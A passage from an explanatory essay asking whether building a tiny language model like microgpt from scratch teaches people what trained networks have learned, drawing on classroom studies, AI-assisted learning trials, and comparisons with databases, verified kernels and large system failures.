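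The builder can also count how much computation the network does. Each letter takes 3,504 multiplications to pass through the tables. Attention adds 32 more for each letter so far, 16 for the scores and 16 for the blend. This adds little for first names, but by about the 110th letter attention would take as many multiplications as everything else together. The builder can see from this why long documents take so much computation in language models that use attention. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the work of comparing letters.

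Training also needs much more memory than running the finished network. Along with each weight, the program stores its slope and Adam's two running averages, which makes four numbers per weight. GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, has about 1.6 billion weights, so at four bytes per number these take about 26 gigabytes. The record of the forward pass that backpropagation needs takes additional memory.

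Speed is harder to predict. The commenter who checked the slopes also rewrote microgpt using NumPy, a library that does arithmetic on whole tables at once, and made it about 250 times faster. A powerful graphics processor was slower than NumPy, because starting each operation took longer than multiplying the 16-by-16 tables. Someone who knows how small the tables are can understand that result, but might not have predicted it.

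### Numbers that grow too large or too small

Some lines in the program make sense only to someone who has thought about how the computer handles numbers. For example, microgpt's softmax subtracts the largest score from every score before taking exponentials. Mathematically, this doesn't change the probabilities, because it divides the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount. But Python's floating-point numbers can't go much above $10^{308}$, so Python can compute $e^{709}$ but stops with an error at $e^{710}$. Without the subtraction, scores of 1,000 and 999 would crash the program. With it, they become 0 and −1, and the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27.

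Slopes can also shrink to almost nothing as backpropagation multiplies them together. The sigmoid, which older networks used in place of ReLU, never has a slope above one quarter. Ten sigmoid layers therefore multiply the slope by at most $0.25^{10}$, about a millionth, unless large weights make up for it, and the early layers barely learn. This is the vanishing gradient problem, and it explains why microgpt adds each block's output to its input. The slope of $x + f(x)$ is 1 plus the slope of $f$, so it stays close to 1 even when the slope of $f$ is tiny. microgpt has only one layer and could probably train without these shortcuts, but Karpathy points out that they make deeper networks trainable.

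### Mistakes that produce no error message

Overflow stops the program, but *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* warns that most mistakes in this kind of code don't. The network usually trains anyway and ends up a bit worse than it should be. For example, a programmer might mirror some training images to get more variety but forget to swap the labels "left" and "right". The network can learn to detect the mirrored images and swap its answers for them, so the results may still look good.

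The two-weight network shows how this happens. After each step, the program has to set the stored slopes back to zero, because `+=` would otherwise add the new ones to the old. Without the line that does this, the first step goes as before, with the loss falling from 4 to 0.29. On the second step, the slope for $w_1$ should be 6.4, but the program uses 24 + 6.4 = 30.4. That pushes $w_1$ below zero, so ReLU gives 0. The loss rises to 1 and stays there, but the printed numbers don't show that the missing line is the cause.

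Plain Python hides another mistake that a library would catch. microgpt pairs inputs with weights using Python's `zip` function, which, as *DS 6042 · Lab 02* explains, stops when the shorter list runs out. If you feed a list of 64 numbers to a table that expects 16, the program ignores the other 48 and keeps running, while PyTorch would raise an error. Builders who work in plain Python have to keep track of every table's shape themselves.

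Two of the tests in Karpathy's older guide depend on knowing what the code should do. One is to train on a couple of examples until the network has memorised them, and to look for a bug if the loss doesn't reach the lowest achievable value. That value isn't always zero. If the examples are "emma" and "olivia", the start marker alone doesn't determine which name comes next, so the average loss can't go below about 0.12. A builder who expected zero would look for a bug that doesn't exist. The other test uses backpropagation from the output at one position to check that every later letter in the input has a slope of exactly zero. If one doesn't, the network has access to the answer it is supposed to predict.

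This knowledge matters because many real mistakes are in the parts that a from-scratch builder has to write. *torchtest2* (2026), which describes a tool for checking PyTorch networks before training, examines two collections of reported bugs. In the first, the tool could not detect 6 of the 9 silent bugs, including a program that shuffled its inputs and labels separately, so that they no longer matched. In the second, it could not detect 15 of 18, including the missing reset described above. The numbers are small, but in both collections most of the silent bugs were in the code around the network.

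Several of the 15 involved faults that the author of a 200-line Python program will never meet, such as data lost in transfers between graphics processors. The builder's habit of watching the loss is also less useful for training runs spread over many processors. *TTrace* (2025), which presents a method for finding errors in such runs, reports that a program with a silent bug can produce much the same curves of loss and slope size as a correct one.

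### Changing the recipe

A builder can often say exactly how a change to the data or design will affect the program. If you add capital letters to the list of names, the number of symbols rises from 27 to 53. The two tables with a row for each symbol gain 26 rows each, which raises the total from 4,192 to 5,024 weights, and the starting loss should be about $\ln 53 = 3.97$. If you instead keep the original 27 symbols and double the lists from 16 numbers to 32, the network has 14,528 weights.

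They can also notice when a change won't do what it seems to. Karpathy says you can replace the names with short poems without changing the rest of the code. The program will run, but it treats each line of the file as a separate example and reads at most 16 characters of it, so it would learn only how lines of poetry begin. Someone who had written the loop would know to raise the limit and that each extra position adds 16 weights.

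Karpathy published microgpt in six stages to help readers see what each part contributes. The first is a table that counts which letter follows which. Later stages add neurons, automatic calculation of slopes, attention, multiple attention heads and finally the Adam optimizer. Readers can run and compare the versions, which is good practice for justifying and modifying the parts of the recipe, Naur's second and third abilities.

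### Why so many of the invented names end in "n"

Karpathy prints 20 names from the trained network, including "kamon", "vialan" and "keylen". Eight of them end in "n", seven in "a", three in "e" and two in "i". Someone who built the network can explain much of this pattern.

Many real names end that way. Undecidable's blog post *A Statistical Character Bigram Language Model* counts the letter pairs in the same list and finds 6,763 names ending in "n", 6,640 in "a" and 3,983 in "e". The loss is lowest when the network's probability of stopping after "n" matches how often real names stop there, so training adjusts the weights towards that match. The temperature then exaggerates the pattern by squaring the probabilities, which favours whatever was already likely. Together, "n" and "a" end 42% of the real names but 15 of the 20 invented ones. Twenty names are too few to measure the effect, but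 the difference is in the direction the code implies.

In his older guide, Karpathy advises people to spend hours reading their data for this sort of reason. Someone who knows the data can look at a network's predictions and see where they might have come from.

But the explanation so far would fit almost any program that had learned from this list. Undecidable's table of letter pairs also ends names in "n", and it has no neurons or attention. Its loss on the full list is 2.454. Karpathy reports that microgpt's loss falls to about 2.37, although it varies from name to name. In *Micro-GPT art project by Andrej Karpathy*, a notebook version of the same program, the loss on the last training name is 2.6497. These losses are so similar that microgpt could be doing little more than looking up letter pairs, or it could be doing something quite different that works about as well. Anyone can read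 the entry in Undecidable's table that produces the "n" endings, the 6,763, but microgpt has no such entry.

Karpathy's guide answers the question "Why does it work?" by saying that the optimiser nudges the weights to reduce the loss until they "settle into values that capture the statistical regularities of the data". This is correct, but it describes what training achieves and leaves out how 4,192 numbers can capture those regularities. When the guide explains attention, it suggests that at the second "m" of "emma" the network "might" learn to look for recent vowels. The guide is right to say "might", because the code doesn't show whether the network learns this.

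The same gap appears in *Build Your Own Neural Network from Scratch* (Donner, Geary and colleagues, 2026), a set of notes for high-school students. The notes promise that a reader will be able to build a network "and know why it works", and they largely achieve this for the code. They explain hidden neurons by drawing an imaginary animal classifier with neurons labelled "Fur" and "Claw", then warn that this is a cartoon. Nobody tells a real network in advance what to look for, and it finds patterns that people only afterwards recognise as features. The notes stop before training a network in practice, so readers never encounter trained neurons without labels.

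The builder of microgpt can get surprisingly close to the gap. The 16 numbers that produce the final scores are the sum of three lists: $x_0$, which depends only on the current letter and its position; $a$, which attention added; and $m$, which the 64 neurons added. If $u$ is the row of the last table that belongs to the end marker, then the marker's score splits exactly into three parts:

$$s_{\text{end}} = u \cdot x_0 + u \cdot a + u \cdot m$$

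After the "n" of "keylen", the builder can print all three parts and compare them with the same parts of the other 26 scores. If $u \cdot x_0$ accounts for nearly all of the marker's lead, the last letter and the length of the name explain most of the preference. If $u \cdot m$ accounts for it, the builder knows that the 64 neurons are responsible, but not what they are responding to. Each neuron receives 16 numbers that mix the current letter, its position and any information attention added from earlier letters. As with the "a" after "emm", several rules would fit, such as stopping at an "n" after a vowel or at any "n" after the fifth letter.

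The builder therefore still lacks a general account of what the attention heads and neurons respond to, and how those responses add up to a high score for stopping. Without that account, the builder can't say whether the network would also stop after "qwn", or which weights to change so that the network uses "n" less without changing the other endings.

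## Studies of people who learn by building

Researchers don't seem to have run a randomized experiment on whether building a network helps people predict what trained networks do with new inputs, such as whether microgpt would stop after "qwn". Such an experiment could randomly assign some students to write a network from scratch and others to make the same one with a library, then compare how well the two groups predict. The closest study is a three-hour classroom trial that tested general knowledge of neural networks.

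### Comparisons in the classroom

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence with MicroPython*, Klinkhammer (2025) randomly divided 144 first-year students into three groups of 48. All three groups worked on classifying iris flowers from petal and sepal measurements. One group used the machine-learning libraries TensorFlow and Keras. The other two used MicroPython, a slimmed-down version of Python without those libraries, and one of these two ran its networks on microcontrollers (tiny, cheap computers).

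Before the lesson, each group averaged about 2.5 correct answers out of 20. Afterwards, the library group averaged 13.3, and the MicroPython groups averaged 15.4 and 16.1. The gap between 13.3 and 15.4 is about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for a single lesson. The difference between the two MicroPython groups could easily be due to chance.

This is evidence for working without libraries, but the students didn't build much from scratch. Klinkhammer gave the MicroPython groups code in which the neurons, layers and activation functions (such as ReLU) were already written. The code was for rebuilding networks that had been trained in TensorFlow, so the students didn't need to write backpropagation or a training loop. They may have gained from seeing the arithmetic, whether or not they wrote it. The test covered definitions, principles and their interpretation, so it didn't measure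 whether students could predict how the network would classify an unusual flower.

Students can also improve when they use libraries. Serik, Karilkhan and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Neural Networks to Computer Science Students in Higher Education*, tested a revised course with 85 third-year students at two universities in Kazakhstan. The course used TensorFlow and Keras, and its students improved significantly more than a control group in motivation, comprehension and technical skills. But the study compared curricula and did not test libraries against from-scratch code. The universities' computer science programmes previously had no dedicated neural-network topics, so teaching the subject at all may have been enough to produce the gain.

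Mike and Hazzan (2022) came closer to testing prediction, though with a simpler method. In *Machine Learning for Non-Major Data Science Students*, they describe teaching psychology graduate students the k-nearest neighbours algorithm with pen and paper. The algorithm gives a new item the most common label among the k most similar examples in its data. The students calculated the distances from a new iris to six known ones, then answered questions about cases they hadn't worked through.

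One question was how many times the algorithm squares a number to classify one more dog as a poodle or a Labrador, using four measurements and 1,000 known dogs. The answer is 4,000, whether k is 5 or 11, because the algorithm has to measure the distance to every known dog before it can pick the nearest. Someone who sees this has recognised a consequence of the algorithm without running it, which meets Stein and Raidl's standard.

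Of the 12 students whose answers Mike and Hazzan analysed, five explained the k-nearest neighbours algorithm mainly as a series of steps and mentioned fewer than half of its general properties. The study had no comparison group, and the students had also watched a lecture, so it doesn't show how much the worksheet helped. The result might not carry over to neural networks, because k-nearest neighbours, unlike a neural network, has no trained weights. A person who knows the procedure and can see the examples has everything needed to predict the algorithm's answer.

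Mike and Hazzan also cite two experiments on hands-on exercises in statistics courses. Exam grades were significantly better with the exercises in one experiment, but there was no significant effect on grades in the other, even though many students named the exercises as the most interesting part of the course. Course surveys are therefore a poor way to find out what students learned, but they are often the only evidence available.

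### Courses that report projects and ratings

In *Teaching Neural Networks in Ten Weeks*, Bachelor, Furman and Favaloro (2026) describe their course at the University of California, Santa Cruz, which has no prerequisites. They write that by the end, students can predict how certain changes to a model's structure will affect it. For example, students learn that two layers with no activation function between them are equivalent to one layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. That prediction is useful, but it follows from the network's structure and holds whatever the weights are.

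The paper's evidence is that every team finished a working network and that the share of students who rated their programming skills as very good or excellent rose from 33% to 68%. The final project required students to predict their model's results, but the paper doesn't report how many predictions were right. The course uses PyTorch, so if its students do predict well, people can learn to predict a model's results without writing a network from scratch.

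*Deeper Learning By Doing* (Raschka, 2021) describes a course at the University of Wisconsin-Madison in which students first see how to write and train a simple classifier from scratch, then how to do the same in PyTorch. Raschka thinks that from-scratch code is a good way to describe algorithms, alongside drawings and mathematics, and that it helps students try out their own ideas. He also calls it inefficient and error-prone, so he doesn't want students to write everything that way.

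Students rated the course 4.8 out of 5. Raschka acknowledges that he had no formal way to measure whether its main feature, a large research project, had worked. The rating is even weaker evidence about the mix of hand-written code and libraries.

### TinyTorch

TinyTorch goes much further. In this 20-module curriculum, described in *Building Machine Learning Systems from First Principles* (Reddi, 2026), students write their own small version of PyTorch in Python. They begin with arrays of numbers and work up through layers, backpropagation and optimisers to image networks and language models. Each module uses the code from earlier ones, so a mistake in the third can cause problems in the sixth.

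At six points, the students use their own code to repeat a step in the field's history. They train a single neuron (1958), then solve the problem from section two that no single neuron can, which is to switch on only when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then move on to handwritten digits (1986), photographs (1998), text generation with attention (2017) and modern performance benchmarks (2018 onwards).

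These milestones catch mistakes that simpler tests miss. In one common case, a student's layer gives the right outputs and passes its own test, but the student has done the arithmetic directly in NumPy. The program has no record of those operations, so backpropagation can't compute gradients through the layer. The student finds out only when the whole network has to train. Fixing the mistake takes some knowledge of how the parts fit together, which is close to what Naur meant by having the theory of a program.

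Students also measure the computing resources their code uses. Their convolution code might take 97 seconds to process a batch of images that PyTorch processes in 10 milliseconds, and Reddi wants them to experience this delay before they learn how to speed up the code.

This design is sensible, but it isn't evidence that students learn. A comment for students in one of the paper's code samples reads, "You understand WHY it works because you built it all!" Reddi is more careful in the main text, which leaves testing the learning outcomes to future work. Reddi plans to compare TinyTorch with courses that start from applications.

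The paper reports that the curriculum fully covers 36 of 40 competencies, which is a count of what the materials teach, not of what students can do afterwards. The competencies belong to eight areas, such as memory, training and deployment, none of which is about what a trained network has learned. To pass the milestone on handwritten digits, a student needs a network that reads digits accurately, but the student doesn't have to explain how it tells a 4 from a 9.

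### What builders say they learned

Many builders are sure that they learned a lot by building. *Deep Learning Framework From Scratch Using Numpy* (2020) calls building the most effective way to understand an algorithm thoroughly. Its developer avoided all books, papers and existing source code, reasoning that consulting them would be like looking up the solution to an exercise. Jia (2026), in *Building a Neural Network from Scratch*, offers another such program as a teaching tool and supports it with the program's good performance on a classification task, which suggests that the code is correct but not that anyone learned from it.

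*Modelwerk*'s developer, who built a set of networks in plain Python, is more specific about what they learned. Working through the slopes of softmax, which they had glossed over many times, made them see that changing one score changes every probability. They already knew "intellectually" that the shortcuts around each block help slopes flow backwards, but following the slopes through the code helped them see why such networks train at all. I see no reason to doubt any of this, but it is all knowledge of the recipe. One network trained on Shakespeare's sonnets, and the developer's list of lessons includes nothing about what its weights had learned.

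Raschka (2025), in *Coding LLMs from the Ground Up*, compares the exercise to building a go-kart, which teaches you how steering and motors work before you work on a racing car. Raschka has also written a book on building language models, so he isn't neutral. In his video course, learners write a language model, train it, and then load the weights that OpenAI trained for GPT-2. The same code then produces much better English. Only the weights have changed, and a go-kart has no equivalent of them, so what learners know from writing the code can't explain the improvement.

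### Whether a working program causes overconfidence

People often overestimate how well they understand machines. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. After writing a step-by-step explanation of how each device works, the participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

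Two of their other findings matter for builders. People's ratings of their own knowledge hardly fell for procedures, such as how to bake biscuits, so people seem to judge this kind of knowledge fairly well. They overestimated themselves most on devices with a high ratio of visible to hidden parts, perhaps because they mistook seeing the parts for knowing how they work.

Writing and training a network is a procedure, and a builder who feels confident about it is probably right. The trained network is more like a device, and the builder can print every part of it, so builders seem likely to overestimate how well they understand it. This is a guess, because Rozenblit and Keil didn't study programmers or neural networks.

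Trying to write code can also show people that they understand less than they thought, as writing explanations did in Rozenblit and Keil's experiment. In a forum post, *Should I implement every machine learning algorithm from scratch*, a learner describes finishing a course and understanding the theory and equations, but getting stuck when trying to write the models without looking at the course code.

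But building a network exposes only some of the gaps in your understanding. To finish microgpt, you have to work out how attention blends the values, because the program needs that line. The finished program will print plausible names even if you never wondered what it would do after "qwn". To test whether this misleads people, researchers could ask builders to rate their understanding of a trained network, have them predict its output for 20 unusual inputs, and then ask them to rate their understanding again.

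### When AI writes the code

A working program is now weaker evidence that its builder understood the code, because a coding agent may have written it. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote most of *Modelwerk*, while the developer directed the design and reviewed the results.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial of how AI help affects learning, as part of work at Anthropic, and reported it in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write the full solution, and half had no AI. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz, without AI, on concepts, reading code and finding bugs.

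The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average than the group without AI. That is about 15% of the available marks, although the paper gives 17%, and Anthropic's summary reports averages of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other. The AI group wasn't significantly faster either. The largest gap was on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the group without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them without help. The group without AI also rated its own learning higher, so people had some sense of what they had missed by using AI.

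Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant:

| Use of AI | People | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% |

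The groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who were already better learners may simply have asked better questions. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it doesn't show how much anyone remembered a month later. The assistant was GPT-4o in a chat window, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from agents that need fewer instructions.

The trial tested knowledge of a library, not of neural networks, but its lesson probably also applies to the code of a network built from scratch. Someone who asks an AI for microgpt and runs it hasn't had to find out why the slopes need `+=`. If they then ask why, and try `=` to see what breaks, they may learn as much as a person who typed every line.

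Other studies suggest the same thing. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with AI available on request, then without it again. Those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone, although weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. Yao's *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 competitive programmers, distinguishes using AI in place of practice from using it alongside practice. Two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted program but develop different skills, so a teacher can't tell what a student learned from building a network just by checking that it runs.

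## Comparison with building an operating system or a database

People also build operating systems and databases to learn how they work. Students on MIT's *6.1810*, an operating systems course, extend xv6, a small system that resembles an early version of Unix. Their teachers say that after exploring xv6, students will find much of Linux familiar. This claim is not a measurement, but there is good reason to believe it, because an operating system's code contains the procedures that the system follows. For example, xv6 chooses which program to run next by going round a list, because somebody wrote a loop that does this. Unlike microgpt's training loop, which specifies how the weights will change, this loop specifies how the system will behave.

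### Finding one record among 100 million

A shop with 100 million customers needs to find one customer's record without reading all the others. Many databases do this with a B-tree, which sorts the records and splits them into smaller and smaller ranges. Suppose that each node of the tree has up to 100 branches and that customer numbers run from 0 to 99,999,999. A full tree then needs four levels, since $100^4$ is 100 million. In Python, the lookup could be:

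```python
def lookup(node, customer):
    while not node.is_leaf:
        branch = bisect_right(node.separators, customer)
        node = node.children[branch]
    place = bisect_left(node.numbers, customer)
    if place < len(node.numbers) and node.numbers[place] == customer:
        return node.records[place]
    return None
```

The separators in the top node are the numbers 1,000,000, 2,000,000 and so on up to 99,000,000. When the shop looks up customer 73,205,418, `bisect_right` counts the separators no larger than that number. There are 73, so the program follows branch 73, counting from 0. It repeats this at each level until it reaches a leaf, which is a node that holds records.

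| Level | Customers below this node | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 99,999,999 | branch 73 |
| 2 | 73,000,000 to 73,999,999 | branch 20 |
| 3 | 73,200,000 to 73,209,999 | branch 54 |
| 4 (leaf) | 73,205,400 to 73,205,499 | record 18 |

The builder can work out how many comparisons a lookup takes without running anything. `bisect_right` halves the list with each comparison, so it needs at most seven to choose among 100 branches ($2^7 = 128$). Four levels take at most 28, plus a final check that the customer exists. Real nodes are rarely full, but the code that adds records normally keeps every node except the top one at least half full. A tree with six levels would then hold at least $2 \times 50^5$, or 625 million, records. So 100 million records need at most five levels, whatever order the customers signed up in.

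The builder can also predict exactly what a mistake would do. `bisect_left` counts only the separators strictly smaller than the customer number. If a programmer used it in the upper nodes by mistake, the search for customer 73,000,000 would go down branch 72, and the program would report that no such customer existed. In the full tree, the same would happen for every customer whose number ends in 00 except customer 0, so the builder can list all 999,999 customers the program would fail to find.

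By contrast, the trained microgpt might put "a" after "emm". Its builder can list the 3,632 multiplications that process the second "m", but can't tell from the code what any of them contributes to that choice, or why the weight in one of them is 0.21 and not −0.4.

The database's programmers didn't choose all its numbers either. Nobody typed 73,000,000 into the code above, and its author may never see the shop's customer list. Guest and colleagues are right to compare networks to databases in this respect. But the programmers did choose a rule that customers to the left of any separator have smaller numbers than it, and customers to the right have numbers at least as large. The lookup works for any shop because of that rule. microgpt's builder never wrote a rule for what a weight has to mean, so training can give any weight any value as long as the loss falls.

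The four tests of understanding (Naur's three abilities and prediction) therefore give very different results:

| Test | B-tree lookup | microgpt's "a" after "emm" |
|---|---|---|
| Connect a part to the world | 73,000,000 divides earlier customers from later ones | The builder can't say what a given weight stands for |
| Justify a part | `bisect_right` is there for customers whose number equals a separator | The weight has its value because training reduced the loss |
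| Make a change | To list a range of customers, link each leaf to the next | To make "a" rarer after "emm" alone, retrain and see what else changes |
| Predict a new case | At most five levels, for any customer | A letter or the end of the name, but perhaps not the same one after "zumm" |

### Proving that a kernel is correct

People can do much more with hand-written code than explain one lookup. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the C code of an operating system kernel matches its specification. The kernel is the part of an operating system with unlimited access to the hardware, so a mistake in it can affect every other program. seL4 is a very small kernel, with 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly language. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that built it, the proof covers 7,500 of the C lines and leaves out the 1,200 that start the machine.

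The proof is about 200,000 lines long, far longer than the program, and a computer checked every step. Klein and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 person-years, with 11 spent on seL4 itself and the rest on tools and research that other projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel had taken only 2.2 person-years.

The specification describes what each request to the kernel should do, but not how. The proof pairs each state of the C program with a state in the specification, and shows that whenever the C program takes a step, the specification allows a step that leads to a matching state. Repeating this argument covers every possible run, so the C code can never do anything the specification forbids. The proof also implies that the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop.

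To do this, Klein and colleagues had to prove more than 150 invariants, which are facts that hold before and after every operation. Some of them explain why one quick check makes it safe to reuse a block of memory. Programs reach memory through access tokens called capabilities, which the kernel arranges in a tree. Every object in use has a capability, and the capability for any object inside a block descends from the block's own. So if the block's capability has no children, nothing inside the block is in use, and the kernel doesn't need to search the rest of memory. This is an unusually complete explanation of why part of a program is the way it is.

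Even so, ordinary use had revealed 16 defects in the kernel's C code before verification started in earnest, and the proof revealed another 144. Most were simple mistakes, such as typos or misreadings of the specification. Writing the whole kernel gave its developers a good understanding of the design, but they still didn't know everything the code would do.

The 2009 proof also assumed that the hardware and the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, were correct. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, explains that later work removed the need to trust the compiler, and that the proofs have grown to well over a million lines. They still apply only when seL4 runs on a single processor core. Heiser notes that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. That makes it very hard to verify a mainstream operating system, which has tens of millions of lines of code.

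With AI, verification takes much less effort. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6 in 102 days, with AI agents writing most of the 1.6-million-line proof. xv6 has only 6,657 lines of code, but it runs on several cores, and the proof also covers a few ordinary programs running on top of it. For instance, the theorem guarantees that if a user types `echo hello world` and nothing goes wrong, the system can't print anything except `hello world`, though it doesn't guarantee that the system will print anything.

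A computer checks those 1.6 million lines, so a person could know that xv6 is correct without reading them or knowing why it is correct. In practice, the researchers still had to understand a lot. At first, the agents wrote specifications in terms of the raw contents of disk blocks, and the work became too complicated for them to finish. The agents succeeded after Kaashoek and Zeldovich made them reason about files and directories instead. When agents spent days on other tasks without making progress, the researchers usually found that they themselves hadn't fully understood the problem they had set.

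### Why nobody can specify a cat

Proving that an image network recognises cats correctly would require a specification of which images show a cat. For colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, it would have to state which combinations of 150,528 numbers show a cat, and nobody knows how to write that down. People train networks for this job because they can recognise a cat but can't define one in terms of pixels.

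Labelled photographs don't supply the missing specification, because they give the right answers only for the pictures that have been labelled, and the network has to work on others to be useful. What most people would say is in a picture is a sensible standard for testing the network. But that standard is a fact about people, and a proof would need a mathematical statement about pixels.

Kernels have a version of this problem too. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* warns that a formal proof establishes exactly what you stated, which may not be what you meant. Heiser adds that nobody can prove that a specification has all the properties people expect, because expectations are informal. Still, seL4's developers could write down what should happen when a program requests memory and then prove that the kernel does it, whereas the cat network's whole task is an informal expectation.

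People can prove narrower things about an image network, such as that changing the brightness of any pixels in one particular photograph by less than 1% won't change the network's answer. Such a proof would be useful, but it would also hold for a network that gave every picture the same label.

Some networks do have a specification. The two-weight network from earlier was supposed to give 1 for an input of 2, and anyone can check that it does. A network that should output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 has only four cases to check. So whether a specification is possible depends on the task, not on the use of trained weights. But checking the four cases shows only that the network's answers are right, not how it gets them, since you can do it without looking at the weights.

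### When the builders of ordinary systems were wrong

The comparison so far has favoured ordinary software, partly because the examples were a B-tree lookup, which is short, and seL4, which is exceptional. Larger systems have sometimes gone wrong in ways their builders did not expect.

PostgreSQL is a widely used database. When a program writes to a file, the operating system usually keeps the data in memory and copies it to the disk later. To make sure the data is safely on the disk, a program calls `fsync`, which waits for the copying to finish. Corbet (2018) reported in *PostgreSQL's fsync() surprise* that PostgreSQL's developers had discovered that the operating system's handling of disk errors could lose data without reporting the loss to the database.

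PostgreSQL relied on the natural assumption, described in Tech in Japan's *Surprise fsync PostgreSQL*, that if `fsync` succeeds, everything written since the last successful call is safely stored. If the disk fails while the operating system is copying the data, `fsync` reports an error and PostgreSQL tries again. On Linux, the operating system might already have marked the lost data as saved. The second call then has nothing left to copy and succeeds, and PostgreSQL proceeds as if the data were on the disk.

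This was rare. PostgreSQL developer Andres Freund pointed out in a mailing-list reply (Freund, 2018) that it happens only when the storage itself fails. But other databases were affected too, and the PostgreSQL wiki's *Fsync Errors* lists similar changes in the storage code of MySQL and MongoDB. According to the talk notes *postgresql vs. fsync 2019*, the remedy is for PostgreSQL to shut down on purpose after such an error and rebuild the data from its log.

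The PostgreSQL developers understood their own code but were wrong about how the Linux code behaved. Once they knew that, they could find the line that retried the operation, explain what they had intended it to do, and replace it. They could also ask the Linux developers about their code. *PostgreSQL visits LSFMM* (Edge, 2018) describes Freund explaining PostgreSQL's assumptions to Linux file system developers, who were already close to a solution.

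The Linux scheduler itself contained a faulty assumption. A scheduler decides which waiting task runs on which processor core, and its basic requirement is that a ready task should run if a core is free. Lozi, Lepers and colleagues (2016), in *The Linux Scheduler*, found that Linux often violated this requirement, leaving cores idle for seconds while tasks waited. A commercial database lost 14–23% of its speed on a standard benchmark, and some scientific programs ran many times slower.

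Lozi and colleagues describe a 64-core machine on which two people ran statistical programs while a third compiled a large program using dozens of tasks. To share the machine fairly between users, Linux counted each of the compiler's tasks as a small fraction of a full load. To save time, it compared the average load of groups of cores instead of checking every core.

Both choices are reasonable, but together they can leave cores idle while tasks wait. Suppose the compiler has 64 tasks, so each counts as 1/64. One group of eight cores runs a single statistical task, which counts as 1, and its other seven cores are idle. Its average load is 1/8. Another group of eight has 16 compiler tasks, two per core, and its average load is only $16/64 \div 8 = 1/32$. Because the first group's average load is four times as high, it doesn't take any of the waiting tasks.

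That explanation is easy to follow and leads directly to a fix, which is to stop relying on the average. Nobody has an explanation like that for the arms on Google's dumbbells. But the scheduler's developers had access to their code for years and didn't notice the problem. UBC ECE's *The Linux Scheduler* (2016), a news item from the university department of one of the researchers, reports that people considered scheduling a solved problem in 2000. Multicore processors then required new optimisations, which made schedulers complicated and prone to bugs. Lozi and colleagues identified exactly what was wrong, but they warn that their fixes may slow down other programs or waste energy.

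Large internet services can fail even when every line of code does what its author wanted. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Another job briefly cuts its capacity to 600. Requests start to time out, and the programs that sent them try again, which doubles the load to 1,400. When the other job finishes, capacity returns to 1,000, but the service stays overloaded because requests keep timing out and the programs keep retrying, which holds the load at 1,400.

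In this simple version, a builder who thinks of the problem can work out when it will happen. If the normal load were 450 and a deeper slowdown cut the capacity to 400, retries would raise the load to 900, and the service would recover once it could handle 1,000 again. With a normal load above 500, any slowdown bad enough to start the retries would leave the service overloaded even after its capacity returned. In a real service with thousands of machines, the hard part is thinking of the problem beforehand. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the term, says that such failures are much easier to explain afterwards than to predict. They can happen without broken hardware, wrong settings or software bugs, and the paper often traces them to features meant to make the system faster or more reliable.

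Huang and colleagues studied 22 metastable failures from public reports, and classify 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud service over a decade as metastable. There are too many combinations of load, settings and faults to test them all. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues call testing infeasible unless engineers first narrow down the search.

No line of code in such a service describes permanent overload, just as no line of microgpt describes what follows "zumm". A large service and a neural network therefore differ only in degree in how hard they are to predict. They differ more clearly after a failure. Engineers can trace the overload to the retries, and they know somebody added retries so that a single lost request wouldn't spoil a customer's order. They can keep that purpose and change the method, for example by limiting how many retries each program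 may send. microgpt's builder can trace an odd name to particular weights, but nobody chose those weights for a purpose that a fix could preserve.

Even this advantage shrinks as systems grow. Nobody has read all the tens of millions of lines in a mainstream operating system, and Heiser estimates that such a system contains thousands of faults. Each line's author had a reason for writing it, but may have left long ago without recording that reason.

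Small systems can also have bugs that their builders miss. The proof of xv6 exposed ten bugs in a kernel that Kaashoek had helped to write and that MIT students study every year. One was in the command that stops a program by its number. If a user asked to stop program 0, which doesn't exist, the kernel marked an empty slot in its list of programs, and the next program to get that slot stopped as soon as it started. The people who wrote and taught the code had missed this, though it is obvious to someone who knows about the mark.

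### A known chip, studied as if it were a brain

In all these cases, the investigators had code with names and comments in it. Jonas and Kording (2017) tried working without either in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, with the methods neuroscientists use on brains. Electrical engineers know how this chip works at every level. It reads an instruction, decodes it and sends numbers to a unit that can add them. That unit contains one-bit adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the methods would recover any of this.

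Jonas and Kording had better data than any neuroscientist. Other researchers had photographed the chip, mapped its 3,510 main transistors and their connections, and used the map to build a simulator accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording could therefore record or alter anything they liked while the simulated chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

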